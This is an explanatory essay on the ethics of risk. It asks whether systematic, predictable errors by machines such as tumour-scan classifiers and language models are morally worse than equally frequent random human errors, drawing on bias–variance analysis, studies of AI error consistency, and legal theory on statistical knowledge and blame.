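# Whether Predictable Machine Errors Are Morally Worse Than Equally Frequent Random Human Errors

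## What is being compared

When a machine takes over work in which mistakes hurt people, hospitals, regulators and the public usually compare it with people by counting, for example, how many tumours a program and a radiologist each overlook, or how many people die per million miles with and without a human driver. These counts don't show the pattern of the errors. A program may fail on every case of a certain kind, while people's errors are scattered across cases with nothing obvious in common. The question, which belongs to the ethics of risk, is whether this difference in pattern makes the machine's errors morally worse when the counts are the same.

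Many people feel that predictable machine errors are morally worse than equally frequent random human errors. Daniele Proverbio, a researcher in complex systems, illustrates this with road deaths in The House of Ethics' *AIs and the principle of proportionate benefits*. About 1,600 people died in car collisions in the UK in 2024. If driverless cars cut that by 40 per cent, to 960, Proverbio thinks people would still find the deaths unacceptable, because they attribute many human crashes to chance and nearly all machine crashes to a systematic fault. The example doesn't isolate that feeling, because the death tolls differ. Proverbio also points out that a handful of manufacturers would answer for the 960 deaths, while millions of drivers share responsibility for the 1,600, which is a separate reason for discomfort.

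### One hundred missed tumours

In a hypothetical case, human readers and a machine each read the same 10,000 scans, all of which show a tumour. The human readers miss 100 tumours, with no pattern in size or type. The machine also misses 100, but it never flags one rare type of tumour, which accounts for all 100 misses.

The machine's misses are *systematic errors*, meaning they recur whenever a certain kind of case comes up. The human misses are *random errors* because no known feature of the case predicts them, so each might have happened in any similar case. If someone later noticed that the readers tend to overlook tumours close to a bone, some errors that had seemed random would turn out to be systematic.

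Everything else is assumed to be equal. Each missed tumour does the same harm to its patient, so the rare type is no deadlier than the others. The machine and the readers cost the same, work at the same speed and raise the same number of false alarms. Each scan is read once.

Real systems can resemble the machine in this example, though less neatly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined models that had good average scores but did worse on some groups of cases. One model caught 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. Another, which looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, scored 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for patients who did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. A chest drain is the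 usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Four in five of the cases had drains, and the overall score of 0.87 did not reveal the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats such failures as a current problem, partly because the subsets that matter clinically often don't match the categories developers have recorded.

In the chest X-ray case, the neglected patients also stood to lose more. This difference in severity would count against the model on almost any moral view, so the invented example removes it and leaves only the difference in the pattern of errors.

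The natural starting point, then, is that the two sets of misses are equally bad. The clearest defence of this *equal-harm default* comes from consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which only consequences decide what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic utilitarian version ranks acts by total good minus total bad, and gives a benefit to one person the same weight as a similar benefit to anyone else. Replacing the readers with the machine changes which patients go home undiagnosed but not the total harm. Anyone who thinks the machine is worse therefore needs a reason other than the amount of harm.

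Some consequentialists could still rank one method above the other. The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used the distribution of goods to break ties between otherwise equal outcomes, and here the totals tie exactly. But his tie-breaker may not help, because both methods leave 100 people undiagnosed and 9,900 diagnosed after the scans, so the distributions have the same shape. Any unfairness would lie in the chances people had before the scans.

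Critics of the default object to comparing risks only by their total harm. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, argued that risks do not simply exist; people take them, run them or impose them on others. Agency, intention, consent and equity therefore belong in the assessment along with probability and harm. In one of Hansson's examples, two chemicals each give cancer to 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. One causes a liver cancer that hardly ever occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim. The other raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, and nobody can say which 5 of the roughly 15 patients it made ill. Hansson used the example to discuss detecting risks, but it also bears on blame and redress, since only the liver patients can show what caused their illness. The example makes it hard to hold that equal totals settle every moral question about the two chemicals,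 though it does not prove that either is worse.

### Four properties that travel together

"Predictable and systematic" combines at least four properties: an error may be repeatable, be foreseeable, fall on certain people, or occur in many places at once. Popular complaints about AI tend to mention these properties without separating them. A commentary on om.co (2026) about programs that write code contrasts human mistakes, which are usually local, with a model's mistakes, which can recur "consistently, at scale". This contrast involves both repetition and spread, but an error can have either property without the other. The tumour example can be adjusted to vary one property at a time.

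An error is **repeatable** if the same system makes it again on the same case, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. A machine might miss 100 tumours that have nothing in common, just as the human readers do, but miss the same 100 every time the hospital runs it. The misses would not be concentrated in any group of patients, and nobody could have picked them out in advance. Running the program again would catch none of the missed tumours, whereas a second human reading would catch about 99 of the readers' 100 if the second reader also misses 1 tumour in 100, independently of the first. If each scan is read only once, though, repeatability by itself harms no additional patients.

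An error can be repeatable without anyone being able to predict it. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. It notes that the causes may be known or unknown. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy has a systematic error even before anybody has checked it.

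Safety engineering goes further and nearly reverses the ordinary meanings of "random" and "systematic". Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Random hardware failures, which come from parts wearing out, occur "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like; Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) gives the same wording. Engineers cannot put an accurate rate on systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that trigger them. Ladkin warns that "random" in this standard means only that equipment breaks, which differs from the statistical meaning.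 A radiologist's lapse is not a hardware failure either, but the definitions still show that a flaw can produce the same result every time without anyone having predicted it.

Suppose the rare tumour type was unknown to medicine when the makers tested the program. The program gives the wrong answer for the first patient who has it. It would give the same wrong answer on that scan every time, but nobody could have expected it. Once a doctor notices the error, the next one is predictable, although the program has not changed. *Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical paper on medical uses of AI, describes an extreme form of this called a "strange error", in which the output is wildly wrong because of a feature of the input that a person would not notice or would think irrelevant. In the best-known example, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence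 after a tiny engineered alteration to the image. The paper holds that nobody can be expected to anticipate these errors without a theory of how they come about.

Scattered human errors are predictable in total. If each of the 10,000 scans carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a miss, the expected number of misses is 100 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 batches out of 100. A hospital director can know this without knowing which patients will be affected. The machine's total is no easier to forecast, because it equals the number of rare tumours in the batch, which varies by the same amount if 1 tumour in 100 is of the rare type. The methods differ in how predictable individual errors are. Someone who knew a patient's tumour type and the machine's blind spot could say for certain whether the machine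 would miss the tumour, but could say only that human readers had a 1 in 100 chance of missing it, whatever its type.

Harm is *foreseen* if someone actually expected it, and **foreseeable** if someone taking reasonable care would have expected it. The maker's knowledge can vary while the machine and its 100 misses stay the same. In one version, no reasonable test would have revealed the blind spot. In another, the maker could have tested the machine on an available set of scans that included the rare type, but never did. In a third, the maker ran the test, saw the result and sold the machine anyway, hoping for the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar series, in which three people serve rotten meat that makes children equally sick. Don doesn't know enough about food to realise that the meat could make his sister ill. Bob fails to notice the rot on his children's hamburger,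 though he would have seen it had he paid attention. Carol sees the rot but serves the meat anyway because she doesn't want to buy more.

**Falling on certain people.** Human errors can also be concentrated on certain people. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tumours are of the rare type, and the human readers catch these only half the time but find every other tumour. All 100 misses then fall on patients with the rare type, who faced a 1 in 2 chance of going undiagnosed while everyone else faced none. The individual misses are still not repeatable, since a second reader might well catch a tumour that a colleague overlooked, and nobody has yet had reason to suspect a pattern.

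**Many places at once.** Finally, spread the 10,000 scans over fifty hospitals that all use the same program. In an ordinary year it misses 100 tumours at random, about two per hospital, and a rerun would find them. Now suppose it misses none all year except in one week, when a faulty update makes it miss 100 at random across all fifty hospitals. The yearly total and the kinds of patient affected are the same, but the misses are now *correlated*, meaning that they tend to occur together because they share a cause.

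### Blame, consent and acceptability

"Morally worse" can mean that someone deserves more blame, that the people at risk could not properly have agreed to the risk, or that a society should be less willing to allow the practice that produces the errors.

Blame attaches to people, here the maker, the hospital and the individual reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is blameworthy only if they had enough control over the action and a state of mind that makes it fair to hold them to account for it. Philosophers disagree about how much the person must have known about the consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes foresight views, on which only foreseen harm counts, from foreseeability views, on which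 foreseeable harm is enough. The maker who never ran the available test, like inattentive Bob, escapes blame on the first view but not on the second. A person can also act wrongly without being blameworthy. Some utilitarians say that a woman who kindly buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home acts wrongly if the bus crashes and kills the passenger, but that she is blameless because she could not have known it would crash.

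Consent depends on what patients understood and agreed to before the scan. *Trustworthy AI* suggests that informed consent to medical AI may in future have to cover strange errors, even though doctors would find them hard to explain. Hansson's standard requires more than a signature, because someone has to justify exposing this particular person to the risk, not just justify the risk in general.

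Acceptability concerns whether the practice as a whole should continue. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates the question of whether to use a system at all from the question of how it treats one group relative to another, and argues that the question about use should come first. It also borrows Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness. Decisions can be inconsistent, so that similar people get different answers, or they can follow a consistent rule that has no good reason behind it. The chapter is mostly about decisions such as hiring and lending, but the distinction fits the scans fairly well. The human readers are inconsistent, since two patients with nearly identical tumours may get opposite results. The machine is consistent, but it overlooks tumours because of their type, which no doctor would defend.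 Since each method is arbitrary in one of these senses, arbitrariness alone does not favour either.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the maker found the blind spot in testing and concealed it, the maker deserves blame, and the patients did not know what they were agreeing to. But once the facts are public, a hospital might reasonably keep using the machine, since the human readers miss as many tumours. If nobody could have discovered the blind spot, nobody is to blame for it, but the patients still agreed to something other than what they got.

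On each question, the machine's errors could be judged worse than the human ones, no different, or better. One reason to judge them better comes from engineering. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, calls systematic errors the most productive ones to work on, because a single repair removes many failures at once. Random errors have no common cause, and the guide treats them as the practical limit of what a system can do. Whether this favours the machine depends on the period being compared. A future repair helps none of the 100 patients in one batch of 10,000 scans, but over the following years the machine's misses might stop while the readers' misses continue, and the harms would then no longer be equal.

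All three verdicts assume that the machine's errors are systematic and the people's are random. Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe nearly the opposite in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, while large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make mistakes at seemingly random times.

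## Whether machine errors are systematic and human errors random

In the tumour example, machine errors are systematic and human errors are random by assumption. This common contrast is only partly true of real machines and people. Some programs make the same mistake every time, but large language models often get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and people have habits that make many of their mistakes predictable.

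### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into a constant part and a part that varies. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10 and someone estimates it four times. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance of the estimates from 10. The *bias* is the distance from the average estimate to 10, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average.

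| Estimates | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 12, 14, 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The estimates 12, 12, 12, 12 and 8, 12, 8, 12 are equally far from the truth by this measure, but the error is all bias in one set and all variance in the other. In every case,

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

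To see why, call an estimate x, the average estimate m and the true value t. The error x − t equals (x − m) + (m − t), and its square is (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t). The last term averages to zero because the estimates above m cancel out those below it, so the average squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

How error divides into bias and variance depends on which estimates are averaged. Suppose the true temperature is 10, and two thermometers are used in turn, one that always reads 8 and one that always reads 12. Each thermometer on its own has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Pooled, the same readings have no bias and a variance of 4. A good deal of apparently random human error arises in the same way, from pooling the judgments of people who each err consistently.

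### Habits, lapses and the luck of the draw

In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, similarly divided errors into constant and variable. He illustrated the difference with two riflemen. One scatters shots widely around the bullseye, which is variable error. The other puts every shot close together but well off centre, which is constant error. An onlooker can roughly predict where the second rifleman's next shot will land, and adjusting the sights may correct the error.

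Reason thought that much human error takes predictable forms. A 2005 blog post about his book *Human Error*, with the same title, reproduces a table that rates slips in routine actions and misapplied rules as "largely predictable", and mistakes in working out an unfamiliar problem as "variable". The predictable errors are "strong-but-wrong", meaning that a well-practised response takes over where it doesn't belong. For example, a driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home drives straight past it. A psychologist could predict this error and which turning the driver will miss, but couldn't predict which evening it will happen.

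*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, examines variation in judgements that ought to agree, such as sentences for the same crime. *Level noise* is variation in how severe judges are on average. *Pattern noise* is variation in how they respond to particular cases. For example, one judge is tough on burglars and easy on fraudsters, while a colleague with the same average does the reverse. *Occasion noise*, which the book counts as the temporary part of pattern noise, is variation in how the same judge would decide the same case at different times, for instance after a bad night's sleep. Only occasion noise resembles the scattered lapses of the tumour example, because level noise and the lasting part of pattern noise come from stable traits of the judge.

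Suppose a certain crime deserves five years in prison. One judge always gives six years, another always gives four, and the court assigns cases to them at random. The harsh judge's sentences are always a year too long, so that judge's squared bias is 1 and variance is 0. A defendant awaiting assignment has an even chance of six years or four, so across defendants the bias is 0 and the variance is 1. The extra year is a systematic error by the judge, but chance decides which defendants receive it. A lawyer can't predict it from the facts of the case, but a lawyer who knows the judge can predict it once the case is assigned.

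If the lenient judge then retires and the harsh one hears every case, the mean squared error is still 1, because it counts a year too many the same as a year too few, but all of the error is now bias. A hospital that replaces its readers with the machine makes much the same change, so the moral puzzle can arise without any machine. The readers' 100 misses might also come from habits. If ten readers each overlooked a different type of tumour, and the hospital assigned the scans at random, their misses would look scattered.

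Studies collected in jasoncollins.blog's *Noise* show how much one person's judgments can vary. When pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Programmers who estimated the effort for the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71 per cent. Because these people disagreed with themselves, a stable trait can't explain the differences.

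In 2016, Kahneman and colleagues compared the judgements of different employees on the same cases at two financial firms. For each pair of employees, they divided the gap between the two judgements by the pair's average, so prices of $200 and $400 would differ by about 67 per cent. The average gap was 48 per cent at one firm and 60 per cent at the other. That is a lot of noise, but the measure combines stable differences between employees with passing lapses. It also misses any bias that all the employees share, because the calculation doesn't use the right answer.

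### Whether language models repeat their mistakes

Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that language models' mistakes are hard to manage because they are unpredictable. Human mistakes cluster, so institutions know where to put safeguards. Casinos rotate dealers who have been doing the same task for too long, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. People also tend to admit when they don't know enough. Schneier and Sanders thought a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and would sound equally confident about either. If they are right, predictability counts in an error's favor, contrary to the intuition that predictable machine errors are worse.

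Schneier and Sanders give examples rather than measurements, and they list some failings that models share with people, such as giving different answers when the wording of a question changes. They also focus mainly on how errors are spread across topics, but a model that fails on scattered, unrelated questions could still give the same wrong answer to each one every time. They suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers, but this helps only with errors that vary between attempts.

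*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models' errors vary from run to run. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software checked by automated tests, and questions meant to reveal unsafe tendencies. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so those runs were not exact repeats.

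Their measure, *error incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the errors are the same on every run and 1 if they are all inconsistent. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the decomposition based on probabilities instead of squared distances, but the idea is the same. Because the measure is a proportion, it can rise even when a model improves and its answers vary less. If total error falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 4 to 1.6, incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

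The main finding was that errors became less consistent as reasoning grew longer or a task took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors were less consistent in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, though accuracy differed little. In a separate test, they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias did not change. Averaging repeated answers can therefore reduce a model's random errors but not its systematic ones, and asking a different model helps less if the two share errors.

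Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In small models that the researchers trained to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

### Objections to the measure

Much of the published criticism concerns the paper's implications for dangerous AI, but some concerns how machines err. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew larger in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions. RobertM also thought the word "incoherent" was misleading. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent, while a program that rarely errs counts as incoherent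 if its few errors vary.

The authors conceded part of this in the discussion below RobertM's post. In one reply, they accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. In a longer reply, they maintained that incoherence had a complex relationship with size, rising clearly in two of three settings, and an "extremely robust" relationship with length. Those two settings were the small purpose-built models and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither is much evidence about the errors of the language models people use. In their revised summary, the authors say only that the relationship with size is inconsistent.

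*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the finding about length, which is that a short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to fewer of the available answers than a long one. Longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This is a fair objection to conclusions about the nature of the models. It matters less for comparing machines with people, because the critique accepts that longer runs vary more, and a patient or customer is exposed to that variation whatever causes it.

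Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, made a more damaging point about size. They showed that in the multiple-choice tests the measure comes out at roughly

(answers that differ from the model's usual answer) ÷ (answers that are wrong).

A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, because its only wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its usual answer. If it instead gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once, it scores 0.125.

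A model's score can therefore rise just because it gets more questions right. Suppose a model answers ten questions nine times each. On five questions it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other five it is right eight times out of nine. That makes 5 departures and 50 wrong answers, a score of 0.1. A better model that gets the first five questions right every time and does no better on the rest still has 5 departures but only 5 wrong answers, so it scores 1, even though it changes its answers just as often. Graham and colleagues re-scored the data on hard questions with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, and found that inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families they examined.

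This undermines the claim that larger models err less consistently, but not the finding about length. Models are less accurate on questions that prompt long reasoning, which should lower the score, but the score rose. In the comparison of runs on the same question, accuracy hardly differed.

### Measurements of newer models

Hägele and colleagues note that the models in *The Hot Mess of AI* were at the frontier in summer 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Later tests still find a lot of variation on long tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they carried out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Each model attempted every task five times.

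The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Average consistency was low for all the models, and the small ones were often at least as consistent as the large ones. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word, where the model allowed it, but slight numerical differences in the calculations can still change a word and everything after it.

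Coding agents vary too. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 programming tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model ran twice with that randomness turned off. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of another model on 32 scenarios, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 varied. Task length might matter because each step adds another chance of failure. If a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a slip that the agent can't recover from, the agent fails 63 per cent of the time, at different steps on different runs.

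Machine errors look more systematic on shorter tasks. Models in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong list 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even though a huge number of wrong lists were possible. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to pick out significant genes from a table. They usually returned the same selection every time, and in some cases it included none of the correct genes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) finds that some recent models make inconsistent probability judgements that persist when the questions are reworded, so repeated sampling would not remove them.

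Graham and colleagues also asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some from 2026, 175 clearly worded questions 20 times each. The models took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers excluded ambiguous questions and ones on which a model might have no preference, so the results show consistency under favourable conditions. The results do not measure accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong.

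Mortgage checking offers what looks like strong evidence that machine errors are systematic. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models bank statements and loan applications and asked questions such as which deposits count as large. It put each question to a model with different sets of documents. After getting a question wrong with one set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with another as it was after getting it right. The ratio for the other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from "false beliefs" in the model, not chance.

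The ratio doesn't quite establish that, because a mixture of hard and easy questions can also produce it. Suppose a model guesses on a fifth of the questions and is wrong half the time, while on the rest it is wrong 1 time in 100, all independently. After an error on one set of documents, an error on the same question with the next set is about seven times as likely as after a correct answer, even though the model has no fixed mistake. The ratio does show that errors gather on certain questions. Other results in the paper come closer to showing a fixed mistake. When asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, four models picked all 120 deposits from people or companies with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names.

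### Variation and foreseeability

If the true value is 10, the errors in the estimates 8, 12, 8, 12 average to zero and count entirely as variance, but anyone who noticed that the estimates alternate could predict the fifth. Measuring variation between runs shows whether an error is repeatable, but not whether the machine's maker could have foreseen a class of failures.

Suppose the tumour program had a random element, so that it missed each rare tumour with a probability of 40 per cent and never missed any other kind. Its errors would resemble those of the human readers who missed half of the rare tumours and no others. Because the program usually gets the rare type right, all of its error would count as variance under the multiple-choice version of error incoherence. But every miss falls on the rare type, and the maker could have found the weakness by testing the program on a few dozen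 such scans. The errors are therefore systematic, even though the program may read the same scan correctly on another run.

Consistent errors can be hard to anticipate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a small model, gpt-oss-20b, that repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong in one type of word problem when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Nobody would guess from the arithmetic that 2/7 was harder than nearby fractions. A tester who tried many fractions in that problem would find the fault, so whether it counts as foreseeable depends on how much testing one can reasonably expect.

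Rabanser and colleagues score predictability separately from consistency. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on one of the two sets of tasks it was no better than older models' at distinguishing successes from failures. These results indicate whether a user can rely on a model's own warnings, but not what its maker could have learned by testing, which is what matters for blame. They also endorse a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering, which prefers predictable failures to surprising ones even if the surprising ones are rare.

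### Where the premise holds

The premise fits best when a fixed program does a short, narrow task and replaces many people who shared the work at random. An ordinary image classifier, such as the chest X-ray model that did worse on patients without drains, has no random step after training, so any blind spot remains until someone changes the model. Driverless cars also seem to make some errors of this kind, since Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Language models fit the premise partly, on short questions to which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

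The assumption that machine errors are systematic and human errors random fits poorly when a language model works through a long task and the human alternative is one person with stable habits. A model that fails to fix a piece of software on Monday may succeed on Tuesday under the same conditions, whereas a harsh judge will be harsh on both days. If predictable errors are morally worse than random ones, then in cases like this the person's errors are worse.

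## Blame for harm that is foreseen only as a statistic

People who think that a machine's errors deserve more blame than a person's can appeal to what its developer knew. Applied to the tumour scans, the argument is:

1. The developer knows that the machine will harm patients by missing their tumours.
2. Knowingly causing harm is more blameworthy than causing it by a slip.
3. The developer is therefore more blameworthy than a reader who misses a tumour by a slip.

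A slip here is a failure of attention or memory by someone who meant to do the job properly, such as overlooking one corner of a scan.

The first premise is hard to deny. If each tumour independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being the rare type, the chance that a batch of 10,000 contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. A developer who knows the error rate therefore knows that some patients will go home undiagnosed.

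The second premise sounds right because people think of examples such as a poisoner and a pharmacist who picks up the wrong bottle. The poisoner knows who will die, while the developer knows only that about 100 of 10,000 patients will be harmed. If the premise covers that sort of knowledge too, it also counts against anyone who runs a large hospital or opens a motorway. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan described a related difficulty, which *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari, 2024) calls the problem of paralysis. A ban on harming people must also cover some acts that merely risk harm, and since nearly everything people do carries some small risk, the ban could forbid nearly everything.

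### Builders and drivers

Kenneth Simons, a scholar of tort and criminal law, distinguishes these kinds of knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (Boston University Law Review, 2012). The poisoner, who knows that a particular act will probably harm a particular person, has *individualized knowledge*. The developer, who knows that an activity will almost certainly harm someone but not whom or when, has *statistical knowledge*.

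In one of Simons's cases, a builder about to dig a tunnel knows from experience that people will almost certainly die on a project of this size, even with every reasonable precaution. Most people don't think the builder does wrong by going ahead if the tunnel is worth having. A less careful builder knows the same thing but leaves out a precaution that was worth its cost. That builder is to blame for carelessness, perhaps serious carelessness, but few people would call it murder. In another case, the builder carries on with work that will crush a trapped worker. This is close to murder, even though it kills one person and the careful builder's tunnel may kill several.

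Simons also considers a speeding driver. Someone who habitually drives too fast knows that speeding kills people and might kill someone on this trip. A driver who sees a pedestrian on the crossing ahead and doesn't brake knows that this person will probably be hit. Both are to blame, but the second driver is much more like the builder who crushes the trapped worker.

A sceptic could reply that the cases also differ because stopping work to free a trapped worker usually costs little, whereas the careful builder had no reasonable precaution left to take. To test this, suppose the rescue would cost £50 million, and the careful builder had turned down a £50 million ventilation system that would have saved one life on average. Many people would still think the builder had to pay for the rescue but was allowed to refuse the ventilation system. Anyone who rejects that combination must accept either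 that rescuers may give up sooner than they do now or that builders must spend far more on safety. Some consequentialists would accept one of these results and attribute the stronger feeling about the trapped worker to a bias towards victims we can picture. Simons gives the distinction a qualified defence. If the sceptic is right, the argument for blaming the developer gets a little stronger, but so does the argument for blaming every careful builder.

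A developer who tested the program thoroughly and sold it as no better than human readers is like the careful builder. If the developer never tested the program on an available set of scans that included the rare type, they are like the less careful builder and deserve blame for skipping the test. Neither developer's conduct is comparable to crushing a trapped worker.

### Adding up acts and exposures

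As part of his defence, Simons holds that a person does not become more culpable merely because an observer adds up many separate acts, or many people's exposures to the same small risk, until harm to someone is nearly certain.

The scan example shows why this is plausible. If a clinic reads 100 scans with tumours, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 63 per cent. For a clinic that reads 1,000, it is 99.996 per cent. Only the larger clinic's manager can be confident that the clinic will miss a tumour, yet both clinics treat each patient in the same way. It would be odd if only the larger clinic's manager were a knowing wrongdoer, and odder still if two innocent managers became guilty when their clinics merged.

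The same holds for repeated acts. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans with tumours over a long career, and misses 1 in 100, can work out that about 100 patients will suffer for it. Few people would say that a good radiologist who can predict this is knowingly harming patients. The developer has the same kind of knowledge about 10,000 scans, except that the program reads them faster.

The principle concerns whether a large total of harm makes that harm *knowing*. The total can still count in deciding which precautions a firm should have taken, so a firm that sells a dangerous product to millions of people can't escape blame just by saying that the risk to each buyer was tiny. Suppose a repair to the tumour program costs £5 million and would prevent all of its misses for a year. If one hospital uses the program and has two misses a year, the repair costs £2.5 million per miss prevented. If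 fifty hospitals use it and have 100 misses between them, the repair costs £50,000 per miss prevented. A developer with fifty customers may therefore have to pay for a repair that a developer with one customer could reasonably refuse, and is more to blame for refusing.

One reason to hold developers to a higher standard than individual radiologists is that developers can spread the cost of a precaution over thousands of patients. The same reason applies equally to a national health service that could improve the training of all its radiologists at once.

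### When the risk settles on someone

Simons thinks adding up small risks differs from concentrating risk on one person. Under his *special stringency principle*, knowingly exposing someone to a highly concentrated risk of serious harm is especially hard to justify, and doing so without justification is especially culpable. The trapped worker bears almost the whole risk of the builder's decision, while the tunnel's other workers each bear a little.

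This principle seems to count against the machine, because a patient with the rare type is certain to go undiagnosed, whereas human readers would give the same patient a 99 per cent chance of a diagnosis. But a risk depends on what someone knows. In *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011), Eric Johnson, a professor of criminal law, discusses this difficulty for crimes such as reckless manslaughter, where guilt depends partly on how probable the death was. He explains that legal theorists have objected that an observer who knew every fact would never see a risk at all. Setting aside events on the scale of atoms, each harm was either going to happen or not, so its probability was 1 or 0.

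To an observer who knew all the relevant facts, the machine was certain to miss the patient with the rare type, and the human reader was just as certain to miss a patient whose scan came up when the reader's attention failed. People who say that the machine was certain to fail and that the reader only might are using full knowledge of the program's blind spot and very little knowledge of the reader's state of mind.

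Johnson proposes calculating the probability only from facts that the accused person knew. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, refers to "the circumstances known to" the actor. Mistaken beliefs don't count, because nobody can know something false. Under this test, jurors don't have to invent what a "reasonable person" would have known. In a case that Johnson describes, two large dogs killed their owner's neighbour, and no obvious rule settles how much a reasonable person knows about that breed.

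Johnson's method shows what changes as people learn more about the tumour program. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients have the same inherited condition, and all 100 rare tumours occur among them.

| What the hospital knows before the scan | Chance that the machine misses this patient's tumour |
|---|---|
| The machine misses 1 tumour in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The machine misses every tumour of the rare type | 1 in 100 |
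| This patient has the inherited condition | 1 in 2 |
| This patient's tumour is of the rare type | Certain |

Learning which tumours the machine misses does not by itself concentrate the risk on particular patients. A developer may know that the machine always misses the rare type, but as long as nobody can tell which patients have it, each patient's chance of a miss is still 1 in 100. The developer knows more than before but still foresees the harm only as a statistic. This knowledge does make a remedy easier to find, and a developer who ignores a cheap remedy is like the less careful builder.

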